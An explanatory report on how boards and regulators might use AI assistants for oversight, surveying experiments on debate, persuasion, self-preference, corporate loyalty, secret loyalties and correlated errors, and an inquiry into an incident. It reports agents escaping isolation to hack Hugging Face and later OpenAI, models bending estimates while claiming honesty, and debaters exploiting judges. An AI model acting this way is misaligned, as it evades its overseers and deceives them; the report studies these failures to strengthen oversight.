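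These are modest successes. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The debate group started below that because many of its members held a general belief that pointed to the wrong answer, and after the debate it did somewhat better than chance. The groups were also small enough that the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. The change within the debate group is better evidence for debate, since 21% of judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one and only 4% switched from right to wrong.

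People who began with the wrong general belief gained most, going from 20% to 44% correct, but that gain alone is not statistically significant after Carro and colleagues' correction for running many tests. People who initially had low confidence seemed to gain about four percentage points more than confident people, but this could also be chance. In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58.4% right, but the range of plausible values (49% to 67%) includes the score expected from guessing, so it is unclear whether what they learned carried over to the second question.

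Two findings from Carro and colleagues could inform how a board uses debates. First, people's confidence after a debate was somewhat informative about whether they were right. Accuracy rose from 61% to 74% when the researchers kept only judgments made with a confidence of 75 or more. Second, combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate improved accuracy. Majority voting raised it from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident votes raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. In the experiment where people discussed the debate in a chat room, discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

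Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards, so no real committee voted this way. Still, a board could easily have each director write down a verdict and a confidence level before the discussion starts.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them, and the questions were simple in structure. A question about a monitoring system may require several steps of reasoning, and nobody knows whether debates would help people as much with questions like that.

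### Why the weaker models did not correct themselves

If debate also helped weaker AI judges, an overseer could hand the judging to a cheap model and read only the verdicts. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

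They also instructed models to hold a right or wrong general belief. When given a wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 4% to 20%.

Carro and colleagues give several tentative reasons. Debate probably helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and these facts were most likely in the models' training data. Models without an instructed belief already scored about 80% on average, which left little room for improvement. Models with an instructed belief were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that kept its error may have been following the first instruction. The gap in ability between debater and judge may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debater to learn much from it,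 and the small models may be too weak to assess its arguments.

When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate as a panel of judges, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the difference may not be due to the models alone.

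Elasky and colleagues had one model solve a programming or logic problem, a second model (the critic) agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings, making the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. They traced this to the critic being better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and to the judge checking the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and once it joined, the judge did much less checking and mostly summarised the critic's objection as testimony.

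One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This suggests that an overseer could ask an AI assistant for its strongest objection to a claim and then look up the passage it objects to, which would take less work than a full debate. The evidence is thin because it comes from five pairings of models on problems that a computer program can mark. Elasky and colleagues do not claim that it extends to vaguer problems, and most claims in a system card are vaguer than the problems tested.

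### Disputed claims about COVID-19

The discoveries in Carro and colleagues' study were obscure, so few participants probably cared much about the answers. Overseers often do care, since a director may have believed for years that the company is careful, and an official may already be convinced that it is reckless. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people have strong opinions.

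The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical masks. The correct answers came from scientific papers. In debate sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for "true" and another for "false", both citing sources, and the judge could question either of them after each round. In consultancy sessions, the judge questioned a single copy, which defended a randomly chosen answer. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

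Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The table shows these results alongside those of the October 2026 experiments on a single judge, grouped by the judges' initial beliefs.

| Experiment | Judges' starting belief | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | Right | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| | Wrong | 20.0% | 44.4% |
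| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | Right | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| | Wrong | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| | Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |

With debate, mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points. With consultancy, mainstream judges lost 7.5 points and sceptical judges gained five. Debate therefore ended 15.2 points ahead of consultancy among mainstream judges and 4.7 points ahead among sceptics, though the gap among sceptics could be chance. About half of the 15.2-point gap came from consultancy worsening mainstream judges' judgment, so the gap overstates how much debate helped them.

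Debate also made people's confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so people did worse after consultancy than they would have by giving that answer every time.

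Rahman and colleagues then let AI models judge the same kind of debates. GPT-4o scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%. When the researchers gave it the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other traits of a human participant, it scored 78.5% if the debaters knew these traits and 77.3% if they did not. These higher scores seem to favor AI judges, but they conflict with Carro and colleagues' result, in which models with instructed beliefs ended up about as accurate as people. Carro and colleagues think the difference may lie in how strongly the instructions overrode what the models already knew. If so, overseers can conclude less from the high scores, because a model's training data may well have covered masks but cannot have included the alert logs from a developer's latest run.

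### When the adviser is wrong

Ordinary use of a chat assistant is more like consultancy than debate, because one system gives one answer and nobody argues back. Elasky and colleagues point out that forcing a system to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look weaker than it is. A good assistant would be right far more than half the time. But an overseer also needs to know what happens when it is wrong, and the COVID-19 experiment gives an answer.

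Participants did not follow the consultant blindly, since it persuaded them more often when it was right. When it defended the correct answer, 75% of those who had been wrong switched to it. But when it defended a wrong answer, 51% of those who had been right gave up the correct answer after a few minutes of well-cited argument, even though they could question the consultant.

People can also overrely on an AI assistant when it doesn't give a long argument, accepting a wrong answer when their own judgment or a check would have been better. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people solved short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly varied. Accurate advice raised their scores, and faulty advice lowered them below those of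 people with no assistant. Consulting the assistant made people more confident even when it had led them to the wrong answer.

These experiments counted right and wrong answers, but an overseer often needs to say that the evidence does not allow a decision yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how AI advice affects people's willingness to withhold an answer. The 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

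In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In the second, which used prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. A third experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. People without AI got 28% of the questions right with an average confidence of 30 out of 100, while people with AI got 10% right with an average confidence of 76.

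Financial incentives helped somewhat. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for a correct answer, deducted ten cents for a wrong one and reminded them of this before every question, those with AI asked it for advice less often and got 16% right, up from 11% without the incentives. They declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, while people without AI declined 41% of the time with the same incentives. Showing the advice automatically, as search engines now do, had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

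Film trivia is very different from decisions about a training run, and the experiment doesn't show how often assistants are wrong. But a readily available answer seems to make people much less likely to say they don't know enough, and "we do not know enough to approve this" may be the most valuable thing a director can say about a technical decision. A board could keep that option open by asking each director, before anyone uses the assistant, which facts the report would need to contain for them to decide.

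### What the averages show

Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, cover both faulty advice and the correct advice that assistants often give. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, most of them on older kinds of AI. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average). The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content showed significantly greater gains.

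*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that where people alone beat the AI, people working with the AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI alone beat the people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI, such as chat assistants, in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and their update of 26 October covers 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Only a small share of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI again did worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations.

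A director cannot hand the decision to an AI assistant, so the most important comparison is between people using AI and people working alone, and it favours using AI. The comparison with AI alone is a reason for caution, because people add errors of their own when they are weaker than the assistant, as overseers without training often will be on technical questions. Those errors can come from trusting the assistant too little as well as too much. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2023 study of radiologists found that AI predictions did not improve their average performance because they gave the predictions too little weight.

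The 2026 analysis also found larger gains when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and when the AI explained its answers. Splitting the work suits oversight because the assistant could look for contradictions and missing measurements, and the overseer could decide which of them matter and how much risk is acceptable. Explanations call for more caution because, even if they help on average, a persuasive wrong one can do harm, as in the COVID-19 experiment.

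Vaccaro and colleagues call the findings about what helps exploratory, since the experiments that split the work may have differed in other ways too. The studies also varied so widely that readers can learn little about any one use from an average. The data may contain errors, because AI agents extracted the numbers and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### Advice from a very persuasive system

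Recent experiments on AI persuasion suggest that many people cannot tell when an adviser is talking nonsense, so relying on a single adviser may not be safe for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on text conversations that 6,923 people had about British policy questions or a charity, with either an AI system or a human trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

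The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. After about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In a separate test, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

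The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, against 54 for a debater, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt lied to.

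When an overseer takes advice from one such system, feeling convinced is therefore poor evidence that the advice is correct. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about an issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). The obvious defence is to limit how much the system writes, for example by asking for the single most important point in 50 words, with the page it comes from. That takes away the advantage of length, but the point could still be false, so somebody has to check the page.

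Debate depends on judges noticing which side is lying, and Hackenburg's participants mostly failed to notice lies. But they had no one to contradict the persuader. Accuracy rose in Carro's and Rahman's experiments, where someone did. I don't think the persuasion results refute debate, but they are evidence against relying on one adviser.

The result may apply less to boards, because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI systems to persuade, which a board would not do with its own assistant. They also measured opinions on policy, not judgments of fact. Among people they asked again a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a board might vote the same afternoon, before the effect had faded.

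A developer's staff could also use a persuasive system to write the papers that the board reads, exposing the board to it without the board's choosing. Whoever supplies the board's own assistant can also influence its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that where everybody has access to the best systems, power may pass to the companies that build them and decide which positions the systems will defend. If the supplier is also the developer under review, the circularity problem is particularly bad.

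### Questions suggested by AI

An assistant could avoid some of these dangers by suggesting questions instead of answers, because the overseer would then get the answers from staff and could check them against records. The debate and consultancy experiments do not test whether AI-suggested questions improve real interviews, audits or hearings. Judges who could ask questions wrote their own, and they put them to the AI, not to a person who had been present at the events.

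The experimental results on questioning are discouraging. The consultants in the COVID-19 study talked half of the people out of correct answers even though those people could ask them anything. In a preliminary test, Elasky and colleagues let an AI judge question the other models and saw no significant effect on its accuracy. They note that Khan and colleagues had found the same. Questions probably help little when the person or system answering can simply keep arguing.

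An overseer can ask staff for a record instead of an argument, for example with "Where is the log of alerts that the monitor missed?", and that difference should matter. Researchers could fairly easily test whether AI-suggested questions help directors find errors. They could plant errors in a mock safety report, give half of the directors a list of AI-suggested questions, and count how many errors each half uncovers when interviewing people who play the developer's staff.

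### What the experiments leave out

The participants had little reason to want a particular answer. Marcoccia's volunteers gained or lost ten cents depending only on whether they were right. A director who blocks a profitable training run will hear about it immediately from colleagues and investors, but one who wrongly approves a run may never find out. An official may worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. Under such pressure, an overseer might look for the assistant's most convenient answer, or keep asking until it appears. Paying people for accuracy reduced overreliance a little in the film experiments, but overseers' rewards may not depend on accuracy.

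The experiments also used evidence that the researchers controlled, and none of the debate experiments included a party that could hide evidence from both sides. Rahman's debaters could cite published sources, and Khan's had the full text, which the judge could not see. A developer, however, can keep its evidence confidential. If two assistants debate a system card that leaves out a failed test, both may argue skilfully without knowing that the test took place. A developer might also refuse to let a competitor's model read its logs, which would leave the more independent debater with weaker evidence.

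The remaining gap is harder to close because researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge. Carro and colleagues therefore chose questions with facts they could look up and left out subjective ones. Many of an overseer's questions can't be answered that way at the time. For example, nobody could look up whether OpenAI's monitor would catch a version of Astra that tried to avoid it, and whether the remaining risk was acceptable is not a factual question. The experiments' questions also had exactly one true side, which real disputes may not have. A debate between "safe" and "unsafe" could draw attention away from the possibility that the tests were too weak to support either.

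If nobody knows the right answers, a supplier that wants better debaters may have to train them to convince the judge. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to win, but they describe work in which Wells and colleagues did, using a weaker model as the judge. Those debaters became more accurate on mathematical problems, but they also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

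## Experiments on bias and shared errors when AI models judge AI models

A board or regulator will probably use an AI assistant from a company with a stake in the answer, and experiments can show part of the harm this does. Researchers have had AI models grade each other's answers, comment on news about their makers and score records of what other models did. They have also altered models to secretly favour someone, then checked whether auditors noticed.

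### Models grading their own answers

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or that of its own family, more favourably than it deserves. If a developer's staff used their model to help write a system card, an overseer's assistant built on that model might rate the card too favourably because the prose resembles its own. Self-preference can also affect the results in the card, because developers use models as graders. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic acknowledges that its automated tests of behaviour depend on Claude models assessing the tested model accurately.

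A judge may score its own answers higher because it favours them or because they are better. Suppose it gives its own answers 9 out of 10 on average and a rival's answers 7. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with "gold" judgments that stand in for each answer's real quality. If the gold scores are also 9 and 7, the judge shows no self-preference. If they are both 7, it has given itself two extra points. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human scores for the same purpose. The models in that study mostly gave each other average scores between 0.90 and 1.0, so they hardly criticised one another. Even if a judge is equally generous to every model, and so has no self-preference, it is little use to an overseer looking for faults.

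In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found evidence that models favour their own text because they recognise it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds support with a test in which each judge guessed which outputs were its own. On programming problems, self-preference was clearly larger for the outputs that the judge recognised. If recognition does cause this bias, taking the names off documents may not be enough, because a judge can still recognise its own style.

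*UDA* (2025) found that judges' bias towards their own answers ranged from -38% to +90% on one dataset, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. Large models tended to favour their own answers when the answers were anonymous and did so less when the real names were visible, while small models did the opposite.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more uniform pattern on medical questions. Eight models answered the questions and then ranked all eight sets of answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This included two Qwen models from Alibaba, whose answers came last in the combined ranking. This comparison probably overstates the bias a little, because each of the other judges also moved its own answers up and pushed the rest down. If all the judges did this equally, the real bias would be nearer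 1.1 places, which is still large in a list of eight.

Using an older or smaller model from the same family may not avoid the problem either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. When Qwen models judged each other, the judge leaned towards its own family in nine of the 12 pairings. That is weak evidence, because 12 coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

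All of these results come from grading answers to set questions. An overseer's assistant would read one long document with no other document to compare it with, and might show more or less self-preference than these graders did.

### Transcripts labelled as Claude's

Anthropic's own test is closer to the work of an assistant that reads a developer's logs. The company had a weaker model write fictional records of an AI agent at work, and in some of them the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic then told newer Claude models that a record came from either Claude or another company's frontier model, and had them score how safe the agent's behaviour was. It checked whether they scored more leniently when told the record came from Claude.

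Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, measurably favoured the records labelled as Claude's, especially when its instructions reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured them in three of the four versions of the test. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically different from zero.

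These numbers are encouraging, but they are averages. A shift of 0.2 would hardly matter if the grader was slightly kinder to every record, but it would matter a lot if the grader completely excused one serious violation in 50 and treated the rest fairly.

Anthropic also used records that none of the tested models had written, so that only the label varied. The test therefore doesn't measure favouritism triggered by a familiar style. Since large models in the *UDA* experiments were fairer when they could see the names, a test that shows the names may understate the problem. It also can't detect an error that a grader makes whichever label it sees. If Claude models tended to overlook a certain trick, they would overlook it under either label and the test would show no bias. This limit matters when a developer has one of its models review the safety report on another, as Anthropic has done.

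### News stories about the supplier

Overseers mostly want to know whether the company behaved well, and a model could judge its own answers fairly but its maker's conduct too leniently. Finke and Casper (2026) ran the best test of this in *Corporate Loyalty*, registering their method in advance. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked about each story in some of 25 ways, such as whether the article was correct and how it reflected on the company. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for their language, content and completeness.

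Some models are less critical than others in general, and some stories are less damning than others. Finke and Casper estimated and removed both effects. They then measured how much more favourably a company's models discussed stories about that company than the rest of the data would predict, which they call partiality. A score of 0 means no partiality, and a score of 1 would mean that a model was wholly favourable to its maker and wholly unfavourable to everyone else.

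| Company | Partiality of its models | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | -0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | -0.003 | -0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | -0.011 | -0.025 to 0.002 |

Converted back to the five-point scale, the difference is roughly 0.6 points for xAI and between 0.1 and 0.2 for Anthropic and OpenAI. In an extreme example, the researchers gave DeepSeek's newest model an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model said no, and pointed out that OpenAI faced lawsuits of its own over copyrighted material. Finke and Casper chose the most partial replies as examples, so a typical reply would look much more balanced. They stress that a user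 would not notice the bias in normal conversation, because it shows up only in a comparison of many replies. A director who tries an assistant for an afternoon and finds it fair has therefore learned very little about whether it is biased.

At all four companies whose models showed a significant effect, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. That might be real progress, coincidence, or a result of stronger models being better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. On stories that broke after their training data ended, two Claude models wrote in at least 23 replies that the user might be testing them, for instance on whether they would believe fabricated documents that made Anthropic look bad. This could be a problem for overseers, whose documents will nearly always be newer than the assistant's training data. If an assistant doubts new documents mainly when they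 are bad for its maker, it would review that maker's incident reports poorly.

Finke and Casper could not tell why the bias exists. A company might have trained for it deliberately or caused it by accident, perhaps by training on its employees' writing. A model might also have developed it on its own. They see a tension in Anthropic's published principles for Claude, under which the model should be even-handed but also quite cautious about causing Anthropic reputational harm.

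This bias experiment is the most similar to document review, because the models read full articles and assessed the conduct described in them. But the articles were hostile journalism, while a system card is a company's account of itself.

### How the bias gets into an answer

A model can favour its developer without saying anything false. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for research papers to help choose between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one, and the companies involved varied. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more interesting by reshaping it, which is a reason to take the duller job. Claude Fable 5 listed this paper in 50% of its answers when Anthropic was offering the duller job, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic for it. It also summarised the paper as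 more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic.

The bias was in the selection, so looking up each paper would not have exposed it. The papers were real and the summaries were mostly defensible. An overseer who asks an assistant for "the main risks in this report" is also asking for a selection, and can check only the risks it lists. Asking the assistant to go through the report claim by claim would be safer, because it would have less to choose from.

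The OpenAI models showed no bias towards OpenAI on this task, and the Gemini model leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results, because they developed most of their tests on Claude models first and so would tend to find more problems in those models. Claude Fable 5 was also the only model that often mentioned a possible conflict of interest, in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. Most of the others did so less than 1% of the time.

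An experiment on estimates is relevant to the claim about 10^26 operations. Betley and colleagues asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one case, the donation depended on an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned its way from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and answered 36 million, while writing that its estimate was honest. The models' preferences here concerned charity, not their makers, but an overseer who asks an assistant to estimate a training run's utilisation and mentions the legal threshold in the same message creates much the same situation. It is easy to ask for the estimate first and mention the threshold afterwards.

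Telling an AI agent to be fair works less well than removing the information that could bias it. Betley and colleagues gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, files of answers that a single model had written but that were labelled with the names of four models. The agents had to pick the best answer to each question, so each name should have won 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. Codex favoured GPT-4o on general questions but treated the two labels equally on proofs. Telling the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

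A board can do something similar with a table of test results by deleting the names before the assistant sees it. This wouldn't work for a whole system card, because the tests, product names and company history would identify the developer.

### Different models, same mistakes

An overseer might try to avoid these problems by asking a second assistant from another company. That helps with favouritism, since there is no reason to expect a rival's model to be biased towards the developer. It helps less with ordinary mistakes if the two models tend to make the same ones, which researchers call correlated errors.

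*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public collection of test results and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second, at least about double the baselines. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so picking the two best models may mean picking two that make the same mistakes.

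That measure can mislead because it ignores how often the models fail together. Suppose two models each get 20 questions wrong out of 100. They are both wrong on only five of these, and give the same wrong answer on four of the five. The second model would still have caught most of the first model's mistakes, even though the two agree on 80% of their joint errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of shared wrong answers by the number of cases in which at least one model was wrong. In the example, that gives 4 out of 35, or about 11%.

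AI models often seem to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions with fixed answer options. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, although with 15 models and a few options, some of those answers would be right by luck. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model made 568 forecasts, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

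When several assistants review a document, it makes sense for the overseer to follow up everything that any of them reports rather than take a majority vote. If one assistant reports that page 12 contradicts page 90 and another reports nothing, the overseer can open both pages and check, whereas on the legal questions nobody could tell which model to believe when they disagreed. Following up every report produces more false alarms, but the only errors that get through are those that all the assistants miss.

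### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction *p* of the errors in a document, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. The share that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If the reviewers are independent, *r* is 0 and the share is p², as with two coins. If they miss exactly the same errors, *r* is 1 and the share is p, so the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share rises linearly with *r* from p² to p.

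The best systems in the tests on scientific papers missed between 20 and 30% of planted errors, so those are reasonable values of *p* to try:

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 20% |
| 0.77 | 16% | 25% |

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, using both cuts the missed errors from 20% to 12%. If their misses were independent, using both would cut them to 4%. With the correlation, the second reviewer misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed, compared with 20% if they were independent.

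The 0.77 in the last row comes from the forecasting study and may not apply to reviewing documents. It describes how closely the sizes and directions of forecasting errors matched, and overlooking a contradiction on page 90 is a different kind of failure. None of these studies measured *r* for two assistants searching the same report for errors. It could be lower, because finding a contradiction depends partly on which passages a model happens to compare, so chance may play a larger part than in answering a legal question. That would fit with the inconsistency Son and colleagues saw between runs of a single model.

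A weaker reviewer can be the better second choice if it fails differently. When the two miss rates differ, the share that both miss is:

p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Two strong assistants that each miss 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, together miss 12%. If the first is instead paired with a reviewer that misses 30% but has a correlation of only 0.2 with it, together they miss a little under 10%. That reviewer might well be a human specialist, or a simple program that compares every number in this year's report with last year's.

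The formula covers only errors that a reviewer could have found in the document. For anything the developer left out, *r* is effectively 1.

### Bias that somebody put there on purpose

The favouritism in the news experiment may well be accidental. It would be more worrying if somebody secretly trained a model to favour a particular person or organisation while behaving normally otherwise. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, call this "secret loyalty". They worry about government staff who use commercial models for research, memos and bill summaries, where a small slant could influence many decisions. They think executive agencies have every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer, but none to look for one that favours the executive branch. They want Congress to set up an independent team to test for that.

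Auditors have practised finding hidden objectives in models that researchers had altered for the purpose. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which the auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and its training data. The team that could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors of commercial models work under that restriction. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports a similar result from a later test. Questioning never exposed a model's secret loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it favoured, and exposed it at most 17% of the time when they did. A review of the training data did turn up evidence of the loyalty.

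These experiments used few altered models, and Lamerton and Roger's were much weaker than today's best. The results do not show that any supplier has altered a model in this way. Auditors may also find a crude or broad loyalty more easily than the narrow one in that test. An overseer usually has the advantage over those auditors of knowing whom to suspect. If the assistant comes from the developer under review, the obvious beneficiary is that developer. Even with that knowledge, questioning the model rarely revealed its loyalty.

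Few overseers could get the access that worked. The European Commission's right to see a model's weights is meant for checking compliance, and it is unclear whether officials could use it to vet an assistant for their own office. A director might obtain the weights and training data of the company's own model, but would need the company's staff, or an outside auditor whom management let in, to examine them. A board would normally get neither for a competitor's model, and could only ask the model questions.

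## Two recorded cases of AI reviewing a developer's records

In 2026 two developers let AI models review internal records and published accounts of the reviews. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to analyse the logs of a serious incident with one of its models. Anthropic had one of its own models compare a draft system card with staff discussions. Specialists ran both reviews, so a director or official using the same tools would probably do somewhat worse.

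### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a hacking test, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to message one another. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that would score their test.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

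The researchers had two main sources: a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, and the real total was larger. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents.

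### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry answered seven agreed questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

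The agreement excluded several matters that an overseer would probably ask about first: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The researchers also did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. Just before the inquiry began, METR had called for a much broader one in which outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers could not run the internal model that made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

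The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and staff collected it. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, which helped them understand how the company had put the datasets together.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of those quotations into the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. In return, the researchers could describe the terms of the inquiry and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where the text notes a redaction.

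### How the analysis worked

The AI agents that did the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI supplied the computing for free, and METR estimates it was worth about $400,000. METR takes no payment from developers for such assessments, but its policy allows it to accept free use of their models.

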